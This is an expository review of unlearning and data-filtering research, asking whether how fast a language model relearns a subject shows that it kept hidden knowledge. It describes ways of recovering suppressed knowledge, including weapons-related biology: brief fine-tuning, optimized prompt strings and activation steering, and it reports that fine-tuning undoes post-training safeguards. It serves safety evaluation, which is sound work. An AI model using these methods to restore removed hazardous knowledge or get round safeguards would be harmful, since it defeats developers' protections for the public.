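Most of the evidence on whether learning speed reveals hidden knowledge comes from research on unlearning. Developers may want a trained model to lose private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the material is expensive, so they usually fine-tune the existing one until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Researchers then need to find out whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. People who check a domain-restricted model face a similar problem, but they do not know whether the model ever had the knowledge.

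### How a relearning test works

An unlearning experiment uses a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. Other methods train the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible answers, or disturb its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) when it processes the forget set. Most methods also train on the retain set to limit the damage to other abilities.

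The relearning test comes afterwards:

1. Researchers confirm that the model now does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set.
2. They fine-tune it on a small amount of data, which may come from either set or from somewhere else.
3. They test it on the forgotten subject at regular intervals, which gives a learning curve.
4. They compare this curve with that of another model, ideally a never-exposed control.

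Fast recovery counts as evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning lowered a model's score on multiple-choice biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, the model scored 62.4%. The test has nearly 1,300 questions, so the model answered about 400 more correctly than it had after unlearning, and five samples could hardly have taught it that many answers.

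Results like this made the relearning test standard. Tests that change the weights little or not at all can miss knowledge that fine-tuning brings back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried several such tests, including adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt, on models whose performance had collapsed after repeated unlearning. None restored the lost abilities, but brief fine-tuning often did.

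### Two models that behave alike and learn at different speeds

An unlearned model often behaves differently from an ignorant one, and an examiner might notice the difference without fine-tuning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then suppressed the Korean in several ways. When they trained it to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens, its loss on Korean text rose to about the level of blind guessing. A method based on gradient ascent pushed the loss to almost three times that level, which means the model gave the correct tokens far lower probabilities than blind guessing would.

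In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues removed such differences in behaviour and tested whether a difference in learning speed remained. They began with two models of 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The control trained only on the same English tokens.

They then trained a copy of the reference model to reproduce the control's predictions on English and Korean text, including its poor predictions on Korean. A third model, which started from random weights, received the same training. It processed a great deal of Korean text, but its target was always the control's prediction and never the actual next token, so it had little opportunity to learn Korean.

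Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the control gives each possible next token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the other model gives it *q*(*x*), then, in bits,

KL divergence = sum over all *x* of *p*(*x*) × log₂(*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*))

This is the average number of extra bits per token that Alice needs in her messages to Bob if the tokens follow the control's predictions but her code is based on the other model's predictions. It is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it fell towards zero for both matched models.

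Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps and tested them every five steps. The fine-tuning used about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the reference model's original training. They repeated the process at ten learning rates and took the best result at each tested step, so that a model would not seem to lack knowledge just because the learning rate was poorly chosen.

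| Model | Weights at the start | Behaviour before relearning | Learning speed on Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed control | Random, then trained on English | Little or no Korean | Slow |
| Copy of the reference model | Trained on English and Korean | Nearly the same as the control | Fast |
| Third model | Random | Nearly the same as the control | Slow, close to the control |

The pattern held at every learning rate. It also appeared in a second version of the experiment, which trained 300-million-parameter models on arithmetic and English text. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The control had trained on extra English text instead of multiplication and division.

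This is the strongest evidence so far that learning speed can reveal differences between models that their outputs don't show. The two matched models had the same architecture, gave nearly the same outputs and were trained on the same data, both to match the control and to relearn. They differed only in their starting weights, which must therefore explain the difference in speed. Someone who could only question the models would have had little chance of telling them apart.

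It is less certain that the fast learner had kept Korean in particular. It had been trained on two billion tokens before the matching began, while the third model had started untrained. The control learned slowly, so earlier training on English does not explain the difference. But training on any second language might have made a third one easier to learn. To check this, researchers could start from a model trained on English and Finnish, match it to the same English-only control, and see how fast it learned Korean. The models were also very small by current standards, and their outputs matched closely but not perfectly.

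In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues found that learning speed depended on how much of the original weights survived. They took models with suppressed knowledge, mixed random noise into the weights, and then trained the models to recover the abilities they were meant to keep. With α as the share of the original weights that they took away,

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × scaled noise

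The experiments used values of α, which sets how much the weights are damaged, from 0.1 to 0.8. The more the weights were damaged, the more slowly the model relearned the forgotten subject. For Korean, the relation was roughly linear, with a noticeable effect at 0.2. For multiplication and division, the effect became meaningful only at about 0.55.

They placed each damaged model on a scale between the suppressed model and the never-exposed control:

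robustness = (damaged model's score − suppressed model's score) ÷ (control's score − suppressed model's score)

Robustness compares three models' scores after relearning. If relearning brought the suppressed model to 80%, the control to 20% and the damaged model to 50%, robustness would be one half, because the damaged model's score is halfway between the other two. At the strongest setting, the damaged models were as robust as the control. Like Ebbinghaus's savings, robustness is a fraction, but it compares scores after a fixed amount of training.

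### Testing with held-out facts

Lee and colleagues could call a learning curve fast because they had trained a control to compare it with. Most large models have no such control. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, regard this lack of a baseline as the main problem with relearning time, because researchers can't tell from the number of steps alone whether fine-tuning elicited knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow fine-tuning, which lengthens relearning time even if the knowledge is still there.

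Deeb and Roger use a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model learns that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and then unlearns it. If the unlearning removed the fact completely, learning and unlearning 1949 instead would have produced the same final weights, apart from the random variation in any training run. The mutual information between the weights and the answer would then be zero bits.

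Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test on held-out facts. They choose independent facts, meaning that nobody could work out one from the rest, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others.

Suppose, for example, that a model has learned and then unlearned the birth years of 785 fictitious people. Researchers retrain it on 628 of those birth years and ask it for the other 157. One person's birth year reveals nothing about another's, so the retraining cannot have supplied the answers. If the model now gets them right, the information must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

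Retraining a model on some facts can bring back others because unlearning may suppress all facts of one kind in the same way. Fine-tuning that lifts the suppression from 628 birthdays may also lift it from the remaining 157. Testing the model on those 157 separates recovery from fresh teaching because the retraining data excludes them. Researchers can also retrain the model far more than in an ordinary relearning test without giving the answers away.

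Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, in its version with eight billion parameters, and tried three unlearning methods. They tested these on facts that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions in groups of subjects with little in common, and questions about hazardous knowledge, from which they had removed overlapping items. They considered only cases in which unlearning cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Their measure was

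recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out questions. It was at least 88% for every method.

This ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because a model that guesses among four options still gets 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. The unlearned model would have regained about 81% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

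Deeb and Roger also checked their design by retraining a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the high scores cannot come from practice with that type of question.

For birthdays that the model had learned and then unlearned, the recovery rate was high with one unlearning method but below 35% with the other two, little more than guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes from fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, experiments in which researchers plant knowledge by fine-tuning and then look for it, such as those with multiplication and EDL, may not show how knowledge from pretraining behaves.

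The researchers also built a model known to be hiding knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge in the first half stayed in place. To make the hiding more selective, they had the model keep other people's birthdays. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but was still 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83% on forgotten birthdays that were not used in the retraining, so this test can detect hidden knowledge even when a model hides some facts and shows others of the same kind.

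A negative result is much harder to interpret, because retraining on some facts might not recover the others if each is hidden in a different part of the network. The design also works only for independent facts. Deeb and Roger note that it does not cover skills such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next, and the same seems to hold for theory of mind.

### When the test teaches the answers

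Facts can seem independent when they are not. Feng and colleagues examined TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark about 200 fictitious authors, and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before these authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose substantially.

Phi-1.5 could not have been recovering knowledge of these people, because they did not exist when its developers trained it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions share misleading patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the author. If researchers had run the same test on an unlearned model, they might have mistaken this improvement for recovered knowledge.

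The best answer to this objection is to put a control model that was never exposed to the material through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays. They could hardly do it for historical dates or exam questions, because Llama 3's pretraining had included that material. For those, the claim that the questions are independent depends on how carefully Deeb and Roger chose and divided them. Knowing the years of some events helps little with the exact years of others, so their results on dates are more convincing than those on exam questions, where general test-taking skill could matter more.

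A prompt can also supply information. One kind of test uses a computer search to find a 100-token string that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information such a string could hold. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, so the string can hold about 1,500. The right answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the correct answers to 55% of some 1,300 questions take about 1,430. The string could therefore contain all the answers the model got right.

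This calculation shows only what is possible, since the search in the original test used fewer than ten of the questions. But Feng and colleagues also produced a string that raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They obtained the string with the help of a copy of the model that had memorised the test. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the improvement could not have come from lifting a suppression.

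Their other criticism is that results depend on the form of the test. Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by the letter or by the answer text to which the model gives the highest probability. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by answer text. The shortfall was most evident after unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), which penalises a model for agreeing with the forget set. For the optimised prompts, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer.

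Feng and colleagues conclude from this that the tests cannot show whether the information is in the model. That seems too sceptical when a control has ruled out re-teaching. A model cannot reliably choose the right letter for hundreds of independent facts unless it has information about them, even if it cannot write the answers out. The difference between the formats does show that "recovered" can mean anything from picking an option to using the knowledge freely. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting and reporting the information a test introduces, and testing the model in several formats.

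### Sentence structure and topic

Feng and colleagues also found that relearning tended to take fewer samples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. It studies cases in which unlearned material returns after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it. In one example, from earlier work by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

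Fine-tuning on related topics may help a model recover forgotten material, but the results from BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, don't isolate the effect of topic. BLUR sorted fine-tuning data by how close its topic was to the forgotten material, and closer topics brought back more. However, the datasets differed in size, and BLUR scored each model after one pass through its data, so models with larger datasets received more training. Recovery also rises and falls during fine-tuning, so a single measurement can miss the peak.

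When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with an equal number of steps and took the best score at any step, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text brought back about as much of the unlearned material as descriptions of the characters did.

They then ran a controlled experiment to compare the effects of topic and sentence structure on relearning. They took a model trained on the 200 fictional authors in TOFU and made it unlearn ten of them. They tested whether fine-tuning would make it again give those ten authors' full names when asked questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in …?" One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for full names in the same wording, but about different authors.

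To measure how alike two sentences were, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence

The questions in the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the questions on the same topic. Across three unlearning methods, fine-tuning on questions in the same form consistently brought back more names, even though only the questions on the same topic contained the ten authors' names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few updates on questions in the same form restored forgotten names, while questions on the same topic brought back nothing however long the fine-tuning lasted.

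Fine-tuning on other authors can bring back an unlearned name because it restores the standard phrase before the name. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", that phrase is "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the phrase and the name separately and found that unlearning suppressed the phrase more. The same phrase occurs in many answers, so the unlearning updates from all of them add up.

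They tested this by rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. Unlearning then suppressed phrases and names about equally, and after 50 steps of it the names did not return during fine-tuning. Their reanalysis of BLUR provides weaker evidence, because the similarity scores of the Harry Potter datasets all lie between 0.18 and 0.19, so differences in sentence structure could hardly have shown an effect.

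The syntax finding does not weaken the case that the names were still in the weights, since the fine-tuning data did not supply them. But it means that relearning speed in an unlearned model partly measures how easily the fine-tuning data lifts a suppression, which depends on the data's wording. A domain-restricted model that was never unlearned has no such suppression. Even if it has latent knowledge about people, there may be no standard phrase that would release that knowledge once restored, so researchers should not expect the near-complete recovery from five samples that some unlearned models show.

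### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Some models recover very little, sometimes because they have lost other abilities as well as the knowledge. Xu and colleagues sorted forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether the model also loses its other abilities. Much of their work used Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and program code. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the mild and harsh cases, the model went through 100 rounds of gradient ascent and then relearned from the forget set. The learning rate was six times as high in the harsh case. In the selective case, a different method changed mainly the most influential weights, and the model relearned only from retained material.

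| Unlearning | Tested on | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Forget set | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Mild | Retain set | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Harsh | Forget set | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Harsh | Retain set | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Selective | Forget set | 78.9 | 37.8 | 46.9 |
| Selective | Retain set | 65.5 | 55.9 | 58.3 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the mildly and harshly unlearned models both looked ruined, although one of them could recover almost completely. Their internal activations already differed before relearning. On a measure of distance from the original model's activations, the mild case scored about 12 and the harsh case about 133.

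In the harsh case, the model failed to relearn the forget set, but it had also lost everything else and did not relearn that either. Its slowness shows that unlearning damaged the whole model, and is not evidence that unlearning removed one subject cleanly. A domain-restricted model could likewise be slow to learn about people because it is slow to learn anything, so researchers need to know how fast it learns other new subjects.

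The recovery in the mild case is open to Feng and colleagues' objection, because the model was retrained on the same material it was then tested on. Its final score was higher than the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have usefully reorganised the model's representations, but extra training on the tested material is a simpler explanation. Without a never-exposed control, it is impossible to tell how much of the 80% the model had kept and how much it had just learned.

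Developers want a lasting loss of one subject with modest damage elsewhere, and the selective case comes closest to this. Xu and colleagues call it only "seemingly" irreversible. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, but in the selective case they did not use the forget set for relearning. A claim that forgetting is irreversible therefore applies only to the data and amount of training the researchers tried.

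A model can also retain facts in one language after unlearning them in another. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU questions from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model the facts in one language, applied unlearning in the same language or a different one, and tested the model in all five. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on the forget set in Turkish. Unlearning in Turkish lowered this score by 95 points, in English by 55 and in Russian by only 16. A developer who tested only in the language used for unlearning could miss much of what remained.

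Some of these gaps reflect task demands. Before any unlearning, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on questions in German. When Xiang and colleagues told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could process the German questions and had the facts, but it had trouble expressing them in German.

Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning mainly changed the network's later layers, which turn internal representations into words, and left the early and middle layers largely unchanged. They recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another by adjusting the models' internal activations as they answered, without retraining. These are upper estimates because the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment using the same facts they were trying to recover.

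This result independently supports the relearning tests, although it does not measure learning speed, since the models learned nothing new. The adjustment was derived from facts about other authors and did not change the weights, so it is unlikely to have taught the models the missing answers. However, the models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that such facts may respond to unlearning differently from those learned in pretraining.

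## Models whose training data left a subject out

Unlearning experiments start with a model that has already learned the subject. Developers of a domain-restricted model try to keep the subject out from the beginning, so the closest evidence about such models comes from ones that researchers trained from random weights on data they chose. The researchers know what data each model has seen and can relate it to how much training the model needs to reach a stated level on the subject.

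### A language learned, lost and relearned

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then on another. Each model had 109 million parameters, and they used about 1,000 hours of recordings each in German, French and English. In their main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 steps, after which it got 13.8% of words wrong. They then continued training it on French without resetting any weights.

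The model soon lost its knowledge of German. To measure the loss, the researchers connected its sound-processing layers to text-producing layers trained on German. After 4,000 steps of training on French, this combination predicted 25.9% of German tokens correctly, hardly more than the 25.4% it predicted when scrambled input replaced the sound. In French, the model reached a final accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

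The researchers then trained the models on German and recorded when each reached 70% accuracy. The model that had started with German needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). This is Ebbinghaus's savings measure, except that the effort of first learning is measured on a separate model that had never seen German. The model that had started with German also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model trained on English before French (10.9% to 14.8%).

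The French-only model had reached the same level of French without any German, so knowing French cannot explain the difference. The English-first model had also started with one language and switched abruptly to French. If learning any early language or switching abruptly made later languages easier, this model should have learned German about as fast as the German-first model. English is also closely related to German, which makes the comparison a stricter test. If the French-only model needed 1,000 steps, the German-first model would have needed 857 and the English-first model about 983, so early English saved less than 2%.

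For speech, this control answers the objection that the fast learner in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment might have benefited from having trained on any second language. Plantinga and colleagues also kept the learning rate from falling late in training. In standard practice it does fall, and early traces might then survive only because later updates were too small to erase them.

The saving is small compared with those in relearning tests on unlearned models, where five samples could restore most of a model's score. Training on French seems to have overwritten most of the German, while unlearning often only suppresses what a model knows. A researcher could easily miss a difference of 14% with one run per model or a poorly matched control. The figure also applies to only one level of accuracy, which the researchers chose arbitrarily, and the saving at 90% might be quite different.

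Plantinga and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that carried the advantage. They divided the twelve layers that process sound into three groups of four. The first group represents raw features of sound, and the middle group is where a simple classifier could best identify phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. The researchers swapped one group at a time between a German-first model and a French-only model. The swapped layers did not fit exactly into the other model, so they froze nearly all the weights in both models and trained the rest on French for 2,000 steps to restore the connections. They then trained both models on German.

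Both models had gone through the same operation, so general damage from it should have slowed both. The difference in speed was smallest after the earliest layers were exchanged, which suggests that these layers accounted for most of the advantage. The researchers write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but elsewhere they claim only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it, which is the safer reading.

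The experiment is modelled on children adopted from abroad, who lose their birth language and grow up with another. Korean adoptees raised in Sweden and the Netherlands have, as adults, relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast, though such adoptees have no conscious memory of their first language. The Swedish group's advantage did not extend beyond sounds, and they scored lower than non-adopted Swedish speakers when judging Korean grammar.

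So a learner can save effort on a language because it has kept the low-level parts, even if it has kept little of what people usually mean by knowing a language. Similarly, a domain-restricted model learning from stories about people might save effort because its earlier training data included names, pronouns and reported speech, but still have to learn everything about false belief.

Plantinga and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of German recordings. After the French training, the German-first model still resembled a German-only model more than a French-only model did, by 8.3% on their scale. The English-first model did too, by 6.3%, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Learning speed distinguished the two models more clearly. On average, the trace of the first language was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 steps of training in that language and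 slightly smaller after 8,400, so its size is a poor guide to how much of a subject a model once processed.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a subject from the training data instead of making a trained model forget it. They used a fairly harmless substitute for biology related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

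The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, but the models' scores on questions about it stayed low. They note that fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, within several hundred steps.

The scores come from questions that are hard to answer by guesswork. In the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, the model did not see the options, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each answer.

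Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged, apparently because those models had no suppressed knowledge to recover. They may still have had general structure that would make the subject easier to learn, but fine-tuning on unrelated articles would not reveal it.

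However, the filtered models could use the same kind of information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that were hard for a layperson alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models, which could resist 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and answer questions from it.

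The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of what the models processed in pretraining, and fine-tuning on them took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data on a dangerous subject would be harder to get than computing time, since the documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. Data would not be an obstacle to teaching a model about people, because novels, letters and recorded conversations are easy to find.

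Other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies. Knowledge of people is a mixed case, because a psychological finding may appear in a few hundred articles, while almost every kind of text contains signs of what people want and believe.

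### Filtering single tokens

A subject spread thinly over many documents is hard to remove by dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this even for medicine, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a collection of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore discards much non-medical text and still leaves medical text in the documents that remain.

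They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. One version of the filter, called loss masking, left the medical tokens in the context but did not train the model to predict them. A stricter version, called removal, replaced each medical token with a neutral placeholder. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

At the largest size, the model trained with token removal had a loss on medical text that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model had learned far less medicine from pretraining than the document-filtered one, a gap equivalent to a more than 200-fold difference in compute.

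The models differed much less in how much training they needed to learn the subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on research articles from PubMed, a medical database, until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. Their baseline was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that pushes a trained model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. The model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one with RMU, the model with loss masking 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many, or about nine times as many as with document filtering. A model can therefore be very far behind on a subject and still need only moderately more training to catch up.

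A poor starting score is an even worse guide to what the unlearned model knows. Its loss on medical text began much higher than that of any filtered model, but fell steeply within a couple of steps, whereas the filtered models' loss fell gradually.

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that, when the error rate was low to begin with, even a slight increase made the filter much less effective. They also cite GPT-2, an older model trained on English web pages that occasionally contained a few words of French. It still picked up some basic French, which users could bring out with suitable prompts. A corpus of mathematics and code could leak information about people in the same way.

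### A filtered model that catches up after 100,000 tokens

The filtered model that needed the least training to learn the missing subject comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine and the same collection of educational web pages. Its document filter removed the 20% of the corpus that scored highest for medical content. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on PubMed until their loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached this loss fastest.

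They compared filtering alone with three stronger interventions: token removal, RMU applied to the filtered model, and their own method, DETER, which also trains the model against medical text during pretraining. The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
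| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At one billion parameters, the filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, which is roughly fifty passages of 2,048 tokens each, or between two and three training steps. That is about 0.0005% of the roughly 20 billion tokens it had processed in pretraining. Filtering was no more of an obstacle for larger models. The largest had nine times as many parameters as the smallest and needed slightly fewer medical tokens.

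Like EDL, these counts depend on the training algorithm. A filtered model of 113 million parameters needed 0.27 million tokens with AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). With Muon, the newer optimizer that Glarou and Jaggi used for the models in the table, it needed 0.13 million, even though its exposure to medicine was the same.

### Why the filtering results seem to clash

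One group of filtered models withstood training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, while another caught up with an unfiltered model after about 100,000. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about biology. Glarou and Jaggi counted the training tokens their models needed to predict the next token of medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

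A model can get better at predicting PubMed text by picking up the vocabulary and standard phrases of research articles, without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model is easy to match on this measure because it learned medicine from educational web pages and was not fine-tuned on PubMed. Before fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on a few dozen articles could close that gap just by teaching the filtered model their style.

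When the filtered models caught up, Glarou and Jaggi measured their loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions and compared it with the unfiltered model's. The table gives the difference for the models with 521 million parameters. A higher number means the filtered model was further behind.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | When it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
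| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering and RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up on medical text after fine-tuning, but it answered the medical questions slightly worse than before. The same happened at the two smaller sizes. The question results therefore agree with those from the experiments on weapons-related biology. A researcher who measured a domain-restricted model by its loss on novels could similarly overestimate what the model had learned, because it might quickly learn how novelists write and still fail questions about where Anna will look for her keys.

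Differences in model size also make the results hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on a four-option test of the subject, so the filtered models had a lot to learn to match it. The models in the other experiment had at most a seventh as many parameters and far less training. Glarou and Jaggi point out that even an ordinary model of that size can stay near chance accuracy. When the unfiltered model knows little, a filtered model has less to learn to match it.

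The filters also missed different amounts. The filter for medicine removed 99% of medical documents in a test sample, but it did so by removing so much else that only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. If medical documents are about as long as others, roughly 9% of the corpus was medical. The missed 1% of those documents would come to about 20 million tokens over the training of the largest model, about 200 times the text it needed to catch up. Most of biology also stayed in the corpus on purpose. The weapons-related subject was narrower and had a more distinctive vocabulary, which probably made it easier to remove with a list of terms, though O'Brien and colleagues did not remove everything either.

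The fine-tuning may have been less efficient in the biology experiment. O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed learning rate of 0.00002, whereas the rates that worked fastest for the medical models were between 0.0005 and 0.002. Larger models generally need lower rates, so 0.00002 was not necessarily too low. But O'Brien and colleagues expect that other kinds of attack could extract more from their models.

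A model can therefore catch up quickly on some measure of a subject after very little exposure to it. The medical models had general language ability, a good deal of biology and perhaps 20 million stray medical tokens, and no experiment has separated the effects of these three. So if a domain-restricted model needs little training to learn the missing subject, that is weak evidence that the developer's filter failed. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that slip through the filter, in which case a filter that works at one billion parameters could fail in a much larger model.

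### Slow learning produced by training

The model that needed 2.09 million tokens had more exposure to medical text than the one that needed 0.10 million. In DETER, ordinary pretraining runs on the filtered corpus, but after every fifty steps the model takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. The filtered model processed none of these documents. If the batches for the ascent steps were as large as the ordinary ones, the largest DETER model processed about 400 million tokens of them.

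The model's slowness therefore cannot come from lack of exposure. It also did not come from general damage of the kind Xu and colleagues produced with harsh unlearning. The largest model's loss on ordinary web text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. On biology questions, it trailed the unfiltered model by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the model with filtering alone. There is no test of how fast the model learns other new subjects.

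Nobody knows what the model retains. To lower the probability of the right medical terms, it may have to represent something about where they would occur, which could count as latent knowledge. Alternatively, the training may have kept medical representations from forming at all. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models contain less medical knowledge than filtered ones or arrange it differently. Either would make the model slow to learn medicine, so learning speed alone cannot settle the question.

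After RMU, the loss on medical text falls steeply in the first steps, which is a sign of suppression. After DETER, it falls gradually, much as one might expect of a model that lacks the knowledge, so an examiner with no record of the training could fail to recognize the intervention from the learning curve.

The starting loss, measured before fine-tuning, is more revealing. On PubMed, the largest DETER model's loss was 8.04 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.21 higher. A model would not predict medical text so badly just because its training data lacked medical documents. A starting loss far above that of a control never exposed to the subject is therefore a sign that someone has trained the model against that subject.

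However, a higher starting loss does not necessarily mean slower relearning. Glarou and Jaggi compared two versions of a 113-million-parameter model. In one, the optimizer kept separate running averages of past updates for ordinary training and gradient ascent, and in the other it used the same averages for both. The starting loss on PubMed was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's with shared averages and 0.47 above it with separate ones. Yet the two versions needed similar amounts of fine-tuning, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as the filtered model. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps.

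Some ways of slowing a model's learning work better than others. O'Brien and colleagues tried to protect their filtered models further by mixing in documents with false biology, written by a language model. These models seemed slightly slower to learn the real subject, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised scores, perhaps because familiarity with biological terms helped the models guess. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six other ways of training 113-million-parameter models against medicine. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between slowing learning and limiting damage to other abilities.

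Training a model against stories and conversations might slow later attempts to teach it about people, but the protection would be modest. The largest DETER model caught up with the filtered model on medical text after about fifty training steps, which used 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining. It was still behind on medical questions when fine-tuning ended at 16 million tokens.

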